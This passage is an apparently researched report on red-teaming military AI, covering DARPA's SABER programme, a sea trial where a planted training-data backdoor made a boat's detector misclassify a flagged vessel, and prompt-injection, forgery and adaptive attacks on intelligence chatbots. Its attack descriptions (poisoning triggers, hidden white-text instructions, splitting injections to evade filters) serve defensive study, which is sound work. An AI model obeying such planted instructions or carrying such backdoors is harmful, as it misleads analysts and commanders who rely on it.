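DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies to bid for work on the agency's field programme, says that most laboratory tests ignore how an enemy would obtain the model's weights and how the attack would reach the model. It adds that most studies use single images, whereas a real drone films a moving scene through rain or glare, and its sensor processes the picture before the model receives it.

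Suppose an adversarial patch fools the reconnaissance drone's detector in 90% of laboratory trials. In the field, the enemy might have a 50% chance of getting a good enough copy of the model, then a 60% chance of placing the patch where the drone will film it, and then a 50% chance that the light and angle suit the patch. The attack would work about 14% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack can be reliable in the laboratory and seldom work in the field, even if the laboratory result is correct.

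Extra sensors can lower the odds further. If a ground vehicle stops for anything that either its camera or its lidar detects, the attacker has to fool both at once, and a printed pattern does little to a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But the protection depends on how the software combines the sensors' data. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) warn that an attacker could disable some sensors so that the system relies too heavily on one the attacker can fool.

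DARPA describes laboratory results as an upper bound on how well these attacks work, and says that nobody knows whether attacks reach that bound in practice. That seems right for one attack on one model, but a whole system gives the enemy more to attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, lists the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them as further weak points, and criticises earlier work as "overly focused on the model". A detector could resist every adversarial patch tried in the laboratory and still fail because someone had altered its training data. A field test might therefore reveal either more or less danger than the laboratory did.

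### A red-team test at sea

In one of the few public tests of this kind, Walter and colleagues tried their red-teaming framework, RED-AI, on Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. Bauza supports anti-submarine warfare by lowering sensors into the water. An operator on shore normally controls it over a satellite link. When the link drops, software takes over and runs an object detector, built on the public model YOLOv8, on the front camera's feed. The boat continues its mission unless the detector reports an object, in which case the boat stops and waits for the link to return. The detector therefore controls whether the boat continues during the period when no human can correct it.

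RED-AI is a checklist with five stages:

1. Agree with the system's owner on the scope, the limits, the team's access and how it will disclose what it finds.
2. Gather public and internal information and build a threat model, so that the team can concentrate on promising attacks.
3. Attack the model at each point in its life with different levels of access, and rank the attacks by how easy they are, what the attacker gains and how much harm they do.
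4. Report the results and recommend fixes, and list anything that the team could not test thoroughly.
5. Retest after the owner has made the fixes, and again as new attacks appear.

The second stage produced findings before anyone had attacked the detector. The detector had no defences against adversarial attacks, no checks on incoming images and no second type of sensor to back up the camera. The marine station did not list the software in its records, which could make later flaws harder to fix. Several of the development tools had known vulnerabilities, though updates would remove most of them. The developers had labelled the training images themselves, so no outside contractor could tamper with the labels, but they had taken some images from the web.

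The team also noticed that the boat's movements could reveal what its detector was reporting. An enemy who can't see the detector's output could still hold up a pattern and see whether the boat stops. This is slower and riskier than querying a model in a laboratory, but it gives the attacker more feedback than the tank crew under the drone would have.

Because a large boat with a sabotaged detector would have been dangerous in a busy port, Walter and colleagues used a much smaller boat running the same model for the riskier trials, and a person kept manual control of the throttle. They worked in Plymouth's coastal waters, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory for ship equipment.

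The clearest result came from a backdoor, which the team planted by altering the stored training data so that a multicoloured flag became the trigger. The detector seemed normal until the flag came into view, even at some distance. It then misclassified the vessel carrying the flag, and the boat ran into that vessel. The position of the sun strongly affected the attack, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the detector's ordinary performance. Large, bright triggers worked from further away than small or camouflaged ones, but a human lookout would presumably notice them sooner too. The test shows that a backdoor can work at sea, but Walter and colleagues did not measure how often the attack succeeded in each condition, so it gives no success rate that another navy could use.

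The evidence for the other attacks is weaker. The team hid a vessel from the detector with an adversarial patch, but added the patch to the image digitally rather than printing it. Even without the patch, the detector's confidence in that vessel was only 0.57 because of the light, rain and waves, so the vessel was easier to hide than it would have been in good conditions. In another image, a pixel-level perturbation cut the detector's confidence from 0.82 to below the reporting threshold of 0.3. Walter and colleagues judged this attack impractical against a moving boat, since the attacker would have to alter up to 60 live frames a second on the boat's own computer, and anyone with that much access could take control in simpler ways. They considered model theft unlikely while the boat was operating and did not test it.

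They rated patches among the most likely attacks because the enemy wouldn't need to alter the training data or even have the original model, but they had no physical evidence for them. They physically demonstrated the backdoor, a less likely attack that requires access to the developers' files.

DARPA's *SABER* web page claims that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. The Plymouth test, published more than a year before SABER's launch, came fairly close to doing this for backdoors. However, the boat was a prototype, its owner helped the red team, and the test involved no jamming or shooting. SABER is an attempt to get closer to war conditions.

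### How SABER works

SABER's red team tries to carry out what DARPA calls an AI kill chain, a sequence of steps that leads to an "AI attack effect". The attacker produces this effect by manipulating the output of an AI component so that the system works badly or not at all. For example, an attacker might break in to gain access to the detector's weights, use them to design a patch, and print the patch and place it where the vehicle will drive past. In his slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) claims that no earlier work had combined physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic attacks in this way.

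DARPA abbreviates these four kinds of method to PACE. Physical methods change the scene, for instance with printed patterns. Adversarial AI covers the computed attacks developed in laboratories. Cyber methods break into data stores, sensors or models, and electronic warfare uses directed energy to disturb sensors and data feeds. Bastian marks eight points in a drone's pipeline where the red team could apply these methods. Its options range from staging a scene so that the drone collects bad training data to degrading the feed that reaches the finished model. The red team may alter a model's weights so that a vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary hack.

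The programme has three technical teams. Contractors develop the attack methods, and one of them combines the methods into a shared toolkit. Other research groups supply military systems they have already built. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. The contractors and the government team form the red team, and the groups that supply the systems are the blue team.

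DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before an attack and must gain access as part of the exercise. The experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker cannot see the model's outputs. This comparison could be one of the most useful results for defenders, because if attacks work nearly as well without the weights, encrypting the copy on each drone will protect the system less than an army might hope.

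There are two exercises, each lasting nine months.

| | Exercise 1: ground vehicle | Exercise 2: drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal camera, satellite positioning, lidar, radar | Camera, possibly a thermal camera |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed towards a goal | Reduce the share of missions that the drone completes |
| Movement | Fairly predictable paths on the ground | Approach from any direction |
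| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

The red team has to fool more sensors on the ground vehicle, but it can guess where the vehicle will drive and prepare the roadside. The drone has fewer sensors but may arrive from any side, so a patch that works only from the front will often fail. A method that slows the vehicle may therefore not work against the drone.

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, and its result becomes the baseline. DARPA wants the team's effectiveness to exceed this baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

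Bastian's hypothesis for the programme compares a red team that has the new tools with one that doesn't, but the schedule compares the same red team at different times. By month nine the team will have spent eight months learning about one vehicle, and some of the improvement may come from that experience. A second team with the same practice and only the old tools would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of experience, but the published plan doesn't include one.

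Each exercise also includes a working pipeline that retrains the models, so the red team can try data poisoning. DARPA told bidders it could not guarantee that the blue team would train on the poisoned files. That is realistic, since an enemy has no such guarantee either. But a poisoning attack might fail only because the blue team didn't use those files during the exercise, and the report should distinguish this case from one where a model trained on them and still worked.

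### Awards and progress

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts are dated 1 February 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a contract of about $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, and SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one of about $3.9 million for BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that more might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

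The BAE contract lasts two years, according to HigherGov. If DARPA counts from February 2026 and keeps to the timetable in its solicitation, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. These dates are an inference. DARPA does not appear to have published results from any experiment, and it may never publish much, because participants in the exercises need secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any paper before submission.

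Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, of four ground vehicles from RACER, another DARPA programme. The vehicles found and tracked simulated threats by themselves, while a human approved each engagement. The testers considered the vehicles ready for supply runs and other missions. One SABER bidder had assumed that RACER vehicles would be the targets of the first exercise, and DARPA did not correct this. If the bidder was right, soldiers could receive such vehicles before the red team has finished testing them.

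### The ARTE metric and its weights

DARPA measures success with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour slows to 10, $P$ is 0.5. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta_P$, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ set how much each quantity counts, and Bastian specifies that they add up to 1. Since all three quantities are in the denominator, a more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gets a higher score.

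Suppose that the weights are equal. A strong attack halves performance and uses half the maximum time and cost, so $P=T=C=0.5$. A useless attack has no effect on the vehicle but is quick and cheap, with $P=1$ and $T=C=0.1$. Their scores are

$$\frac{1}{(0.5+0.5+0.5)/3}=2.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{(1+0.1+0.1)/3}=2.5.$$

The useless attack wins. To reverse the order, let $w$ be the weight on $P$ and split the rest equally between time and cost. The strong attack's denominator is 0.5 whatever the weights, and the useless attack's is $w+0.1(1-w)$, or $0.1+0.9w$. The strong attack ranks higher only if

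$$0.5<0.1+0.9w\quad\Rightarrow\quad w>\tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Doing nothing at all is an even harder competitor. It leaves $P$ at 1 and costs no time or money, so it scores $1/w$, which is 3.0 with equal weights. An attack beats doing nothing only if

$$\theta_P(1-P)>\theta_T T+\theta_C C,$$

that is, if the weighted loss of performance exceeds the weighted time and cost. For the strong attack, this requires $w$ to be above one half. An attack that slows the vehicle by only 10%, with $T=C=0.2$, would need $w$ above two thirds. Weights that treat one of these attacks sensibly may undervalue the other, and if $w$ is close to one, time and cost hardly count.

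The weight on performance should therefore be well above one third, but the organisers would be safer not relying on weights alone. They could first decide how much damage would matter in a real mission, reject attacks that do less, and use ARTE to rank the rest. They should also fix the weights before seeing the results of the later experiments, since different weights could turn a missed target into a success. DARPA allows the weights to change between the two exercises, so a score from the ground vehicle won't be comparable with one from the drone.

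How time and cost are rescaled also affects the ranking. A $10,000 attack has a $C$ of 0.5 if the maximum cost is $20,000, but 0.01 if the maximum is $1 million, which makes it almost free by this metric. DARPA plans to settle the scale after the baseline experiment.

Even with sensible weights, a 40% increase can mean different things. The red team would have to raise the strong attack's score from 2.0 to 2.8. With equal weights, it could do so by cutting both $T$ and $C$ from 0.5 to about 0.29, without slowing the vehicle any further. That could still matter in a war, because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack many times. But an army deciding what to fix needs to see $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately. Bastian also proposes $1/\text{ARTE}$ as a proxy for operational security risk. This is easy to misread because the number falls as attacks improve, so a low value would indicate a high risk.

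$P$ may also be quite uncertain after a week of trials. If a drone completed 8 of 10 missions without an attack and 4 of 10 with one, $P$ would be 0.5. But even if the attack had no effect, 12 successes in the 20 missions would split by chance with a gap at least this large in the attacker's favour about 8% of the time.

### From findings to fixes and retests

SABER will find weaknesses but won't fund work to fix them. DARPA told bidders that the red team would share feedback with the blue team and that making the systems more robust was outside the programme. RED-AI includes fixes and retests, but Walter and colleagues left both stages out of their published account, so readers can't tell from it whether the Plymouth boat became any safer.

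The developers need a report that lets them reproduce the attack and find which step failed to stop it. For a field test, this means recording the software version, the route, the light and weather, each sensor's data and the model's output. Without these records, they may change the model when the problem was salt on the camera.

The backdoor in the Plymouth boat worked because the red team could change the stored training data, the developers had no process that would have caught the change, and the boat had no second type of sensor to check the camera against. Retraining on a clean copy of the data would remove this backdoor, but the next intruder could plant another. Walter and colleagues recommend hashing the data, restricting and logging access to it, and adding sensors. They also tried a model that searches a dataset for poisoned images. It caught 71% of poisoned images that it had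 not seen before, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Such a filter could alert the developers to tampering, but it might still miss enough poisoned images to allow a backdoor.

After the fix, the red team should repeat the original attack in similar conditions. It should also run the system without an attack, since a defence can harm ordinary performance, as ARMOR did on motion-blurred images. Then the team should learn how the fix works and try to get around it. For example, if the developers have added a thermal camera to the boat, the team should try to blind it. A boat that stops whenever two sensors disagree would avoid this collision, but an enemy could stop it at will by making the sensors disagree.

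The US Department of Defense already has a sequence like this for ordinary cybersecurity. In Bastian's account, testers first work with the developers to find vulnerabilities and later attack the system as an enemy would. He wrote in 2025 that the department had only isolated vulnerability checks for AI. The same sequence would suit AI too. Testers with full access can find many flaws cheaply in a laboratory, and the developers can fix them before anyone books a test range. Testers can then use the field exercise to look for the flaws that remain.

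### When the red team fails to break in

Suppose the red team attacks the reconnaissance drone for a week and never makes it miss a vehicle. This is encouraging if the team was skilled and its methods had worked on similar systems. But field trials are expensive, so there will be few. If the team made 20 independent runs that week and every attack failed, the calculation used for 300 laboratory attacks would give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the attacks' success rate. As in the laboratory, the bound applies only to the mix of attacks the team tried.

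The rules also limit what a red team's failure to defeat a system can show. DARPA excludes techniques classified above secret from SABER, although a hostile state would use its best methods. It also excludes cyberattacks on the blue team's command posts and any jamming or hacking that doesn't work through an AI component. A vehicle could withstand SABER's red team under these rules, and an enemy might still stop it by jamming its controls.

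A kill chain can also fail at an early step and leave the later ones untested. Suppose the red team has a 10% chance of getting into the drone's data store and, once inside, a 90% chance of ruining the detector. The full attack then works 9% of the time, and there is about a 39% chance (0.91^10) that ten independent attempts would all fail. The army might conclude that its detector resists poisoning when the red team had only been kept out of the data store. An enemy could get in by bribing an employee.

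The organisers can deal with this by recording where each attempt stopped, then giving the red team the access it failed to get and letting it continue. They should report these assisted runs separately, because they measure the damage after a break-in, not the likelihood of one. SABER's different levels of access would allow such runs, although DARPA has not said whether it will use them this way.

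## Red-teaming language models and decision-support systems

In SABER's first exercise, the red team can tell that an attack has worked because the vehicle slows down. It is harder to tell with a language model that summarises intelligence, because a false summary can be as well written as a true one. Testers can photograph a patch from every angle, but the model accepts any text, such as a ship's manifest or a captured diary, so they can't try every document an analyst might give it.

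The model's answers vary as well. A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a correct answer in the morning and a false one in the afternoon. Suppose that a model answers a certain question dangerously 2% of the time. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the tester needs $n$ runs, where

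$$0.98^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 149.$$

That is 149 runs for one question to one version of one model. In a decision-support system, the answer may go into a report that other people and software treat as fact.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their reporting relied on four people familiar with the episode, and the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes it in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified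 signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that China or anyone else deceived the chatbot, so this looks like a simple error, but the evidence is limited. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the military did not comment. Three senators who asked for an investigation wrote only of "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failure.

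Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's own platform. But GenAI.mil is only for unclassified work, so an analyst who followed the rules would not have entered signals intelligence into it.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's guess is easier to recognize as a guess in a chat window than in the standard format of an intelligence report, where it looks like the work of an analyst who has checked the sources. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were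 more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

An enemy who wanted to cause such an incident would need to trigger this error. Red-teamers can try to find out how hard that would be.

### GenAI.mil and Maven as targets

A red team testing GenAI.mil has to consider a very large number of users and uses. According to Department figures in TechRadar's article, the platform had more than 1.3 million users within five months and received tens of millions of prompts. If it handled 20 million prompts and one in 100,000 led to a seriously wrong answer that somebody acted on, there would be 200 such cases. A red team that tried 10,000 prompts would probably see none.

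Maven has fewer users, but its mistakes can be deadlier because it proposes targets. It also gives an attacker more ways in, because it merges over 150 sources and contains several models. An attacker might alter a language model's input text, a detector's video or the map on which the system places the result. Testing each model separately would miss errors that arise between them, for instance if a detector's "possible launcher" becomes "launcher" in a written summary.

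The models behind such platforms also change often. The department has agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the government briefly banned Anthropic, whose model Maven had been using, after the company refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. A new model may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. The department now wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, so the model tested in a six-week red-team exercise could be replaced before the exercise ends.

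An adversary may have plenty of time to practise attacks on a military model. A former senior official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If that is right, a hostile laboratory can buy access to a similar commercial model and test its attacks there. If the military model's weights are public, the laboratory has white-box access to it without capturing anything.

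### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. It works because the model receives the developer's rules, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to give the rules more weight than the documents, but nothing in the model strictly enforces this.

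Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise everything known about 40 ships. The assistant retrieves a port notice from a public website, where someone has added an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI system to leave one of the ships out of its summary. The analyst receives a summary of 39 ships, and the notice looks ordinary if she opens it. The attacker never had an account on the network and only had to publish something that the assistant would find.

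The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If the assistant can only write text, the instruction can mislead the reader. If it can also send messages, search secret files or edit a list of targets, the instruction can make it leak information or change the list. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. Here, engineers could block the assistant from sending anything outside the network and require a person to approve each change to the target list. An injected instruction could still make the assistant leave a ship out of a summary, because permissions don't control what a summary omits.

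Filters that look for injected instructions help less than their accuracy suggests. If 100,000 documents arrive in a day and ten are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will catch about nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Checking them all will take staff a lot of time, but the filter provides no protection if they stop checking.

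### False documents, images and signals

An attacker can also mislead a decision-support system without giving it any instructions. A forged manifest that lists centrifuge parts contains only a false claim, so a filter for injected instructions won't detect it. Unlike data poisoning, this attack doesn't change the model. If somebody removes the forged manifest, the next answer will be as good as before, unless developers have already trained the model on the manifest.

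Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that AI can generate synthetic imagery and forged documents in bulk. It singles out the risk of mixing secret military sources with commercial and public ones. Armies mix them because decision-support systems generally work better with more data, but anyone can add to the public sources. A digital signature could show that a satellite image came from a given operator, but most of what a system collects from the web is unsigned.

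Ships already falsify their positions on a large scale. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position over the automatic identification system (AIS), and receivers generally have to accept these broadcasts as true. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a Chinese fishing boat had sailed through the Taiwan Strait while intermittently broadcasting a second ship's identity alongside its own, and that another vessel had imitated a Russian warship. ExecutiveBiz summarises an analysis that counted 280,123 false broadcasts, with the daily number below 200 until mid-2024 and regularly above 400 by 2026. Smugglers and sanctions-breakers also have reasons to falsify AIS data, so a military system that reads it will receive false data even when no state is trying to deceive it.

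Merging sources should help to expose such lies, but only if the sources are independent. Let $H$ be the claim that a ship carries weapons components, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two reports that support it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{P(H\mid r_1,r_2)}{P(\neg H\mid r_1,r_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(r_1\mid H)}{P(r_1\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(r_2\mid H,r_1)}{P(r_2\mid\neg H,r_1)}.$$

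Suppose that 1% of such ships carry weapons components, and that each report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report raises the probability from 1% to about 9%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 50%. But if the second report repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%. An attacker who gets one forgery copied into five databases can make a weak claim look almost certain to a system that counts each copy as a separate source.

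The coverage of the Chinese ship shows how easily this happens without an attacker. At least six outlets retold CNN's story within a short time, and the details changed. CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear arms" in TechRadar's headline. Software that collected these articles could count one report as seven and record a more alarming cargo than CNN reported.

Some states publish so much false material on the web that chatbots can hardly avoid it. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed how serious this was. In their test, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation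 and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. Such gaps in coverage are a greater concern for an intelligence analyst than for someone asking about a famous event, because the analyst often asks about an obscure ship or a village near the front, where a few planted pages might be nearly all there is.

In a later audit, NewsGuard (2025) asked 11 chatbots about false claims that had spread in June of that year. Of 330 responses, 94 contained false information, 38 gave no answer and 198 refuted the claim. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel. A military analyst would ask about very similar claims. False information appeared in 28% of responses, but NewsGuard also counts non-answers as failures, which raises the fail rate to 40%. NewsGuard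 chose questions about known falsehoods, so neither figure applies to ordinary questions, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models tested.

Old data can do the same damage as false data. The three senators also cited reports that a targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. Those reports are unconfirmed too, but a red team should test how a system handles a five-year-old map as well as a forged one.

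Armies will probably both use these methods and face them. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes Chinese interest in systems that read vast amounts of open-source data to support strategic decisions, and recommends that the United States invest in deception and prepare to counter such systems. It also recommends talks with China to reduce the chance of miscalculation. Deceiving these systems conflicts to some extent with reducing miscalculation, because false signs of an attack might lead Chinese users to respond as if the attack were real.

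### A red-team exercise from rules to retest

A red team testing the assistant that summarises intelligence on ships would begin with rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the team may touch, when and with whose permission. Sinha and colleagues consider these rules one of the main things that AI testers can learn from cybersecurity. One rule here should be that all false reports stay on a separate copy of the system, because a test document about a nuclear cargo that leaked into the real feeds could cause the incident that the team wants to prevent.

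The team then writes a threat model. The attacker might be a foreign service that can publish web pages, forge manifests and broadcast false ship positions but has no account on the network. A bribed employee with an account would need a separate test. The team should also decide what counts as a failure before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to count whatever it found. Failures might include a summary that names a cargo no source mentions, a summary that omits a ship, or a message to an outsider that contains secret text.

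The next step is to run the assistant without an attack as a control, like the patches of random pixels in the laboratory. The team might prepare 200 questions with known answers and ask each one 20 times. In a hypothetical example, if 3% of the summaries contain an unsupported claim when all the documents are clean and 12% do when one is forged, the forgery accounts for about nine percentage points. Without the control, the team would attribute the model's ordinary mistakes to the attack and miss the kind of error that nearly led to the boarding.

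The attacks can start with known injections and simple forgeries. The team then studies the assistant's defences and adapts. If a filter catches instructions in English, the team tries other languages or splits an instruction between two documents. Another language model can do a first sort of the results, but people still have to read many of them. This model also makes mistakes, and an injected instruction may affect it too, so the team should check a random sample of its classifications by hand.

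So far, the team has tested only the software. To test the whole system, it can give the summaries to analysts with a normal workload and a deadline, and count the false claims they pass on. If the forged manifest fools the assistant in 12% of runs and analysts catch three quarters of those cases, about 3% of attempts will produce a false report. An enemy who could make 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of getting at least one false report through ($1-0.97^{50}$), if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the campaign.

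Reporting and retesting work much as they do after a field exercise, except that the records cover the model version, the documents, the questions and every answer. The team should also keep the successful attacks as a standard set and run them whenever a supplier changes the model. Running the set takes hours instead of weeks, so it is practical under a 30-day deadline, but it only shows whether old attacks still work.

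### The pilot in military medicine

The Department of Defense has tried red-teaming language models with the people who might use them. In January 2025, CDAO, its AI office, announced the results of a pilot in military medicine. It ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises such tests, and with the department's health agencies. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared how three well-known language models summarised clinical notes and answered questions as a medical advice chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

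The choice of testers was sensible. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that many red-teamers know little outside their technical field. A security specialist might not notice that a summary had left out a drug allergy, while a military doctor probably would. But few doctors know how to hide an instruction in a referral letter, so the pilot was better suited to finding harmful mistakes than to showing what a foreign intelligence service could do.

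The total of 800 findings is also hard to interpret. It comes to about four per participant, but without the number of prompts, readers can't tell whether the models failed in 1% of cases or 30%. Two people may have reported the same flaw, and a "possible" vulnerability may turn out to be harmless. CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, which would make them more useful because every new model could be tested on the same questions. However, passing a fixed set of questions is weak evidence that a model would withstand an enemy who adapts.

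### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user persuades the model to break its own rules. Some defences added wording to the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after an untrusted document. Others trained the model further, filtered its inputs or outputs, or planted a secret in the prompt to detect when the model had stopped following its instructions.

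Most developers of the defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The new study instead let attackers examine each defence and keep trying. In the automated attacks, software proposed a malicious text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Depending on the access available, it did this with gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which another language model suggested rewordings. The study also held an online contest with more than 500 people.

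The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human contestants succeeded even more often. Defences for image models had failed in the same way for a decade. The result for language models is perhaps more worrying because people could break the defences with ordinary sentences and no access to the model's internals.

An enemy attacking GenAI.mil or Maven would not have all of these advantages. The attackers in the study could see whether each attempt had worked and try again. Someone who plants a document for a classified system to find gets no reply, and may wait months for a sign that it had any effect. A success rate of 90% in the study therefore doesn't mean that 90% of planted documents would work in a war. But the enemy can test attacks repeatedly on a commercial version of the same model, then plant only the text that worked there. A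 red team could measure how well such attacks transfer to the military version, and the result would be among the more useful numbers it could give a commander.

A one-off test before deployment can therefore expose a bad defence, but can't show that a good one will keep working. Reporting how much effort the red team needed, such as "two people broke the filter in three days", would give a commander more information than a pass or a fail. If the same people need three weeks to break the next version, the developers have made progress. The engineers should also assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what the assistant can do when one does.

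### The dispute over what AI red-teaming is

Practitioners disagree about what red-teaming should include. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to the war games of the Prussian army, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking. In their view, AI companies have reduced it to hunting for flaws in finished models. They want red teams involved at every stage, from the beginning, when someone can still ask whether a task needs AI, to the system's retirement. They also warn that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results, so some exercises may be mostly for show.

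Sinha and colleagues think that much of the answer already exists in cybersecurity, and that AI red-teaming should become a branch of it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, while the AI papers left out standard steps such as planning the engagement and scanning for ordinary vulnerabilities. A real attacker targets whatever is weakest, so someone attacking Maven might steal an analyst's password instead of writing a prompt injection.

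Others object that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software, and that adopting cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rules for rewarding people who find them. They have a point about repairs, since a programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but nobody knows how to remove prompt injection from a language model. Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, but reply that security engineers have dealt with such flaws before. For example, the Spectre vulnerabilities in modern processors have no general repair, so engineers block the known attacks and add other layers of protection.

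Both papers call for testing whole systems. They differ more on whether a test needs an adversary. Sinha and colleagues call imitating adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming. A team that followed this definition strictly might never have looked for the error in the report on the Chinese ship, which apparently involved no adversary. Majumdar and colleagues would have the team ask which human actions or omissions could lead to failure, including an analyst's trust in a chatbot and the use of a report format that hides uncertainty. But a test this broad is difficult to complete and unlikely to produce a failing result. An army's contract for such a test should probably require both a search for ordinary errors by the people who will use the system and an attack by people trying to make it fail.

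## Recording and verifying where training data came from

A provenance record listing each image's hash and who added it would have exposed the training images that the red team altered in Plymouth, provided the team couldn't also alter the record. Much of the work of building such a record goes into preventing that tampering.

### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces any file to a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so developers can check whether a file has changed by recomputing its hash and comparing it with the one they stored. But if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash, the new file will pass this check.

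Digital signatures let recipients detect that an intruder has altered a file, even if the intruder has also replaced its hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. An intruder can compute a new hash for an altered file but cannot sign it without the private key. A certificate, signed by an authority that both sides trust, links the public key to a particular person or device.

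If an army signed a million images one by one, someone could still remove 500 of them unnoticed, because the remaining signatures would all be valid. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, ties the images together. The software computes a hash $h_i=H(x_i)$ for each file $x_i$, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. With four files, this gives

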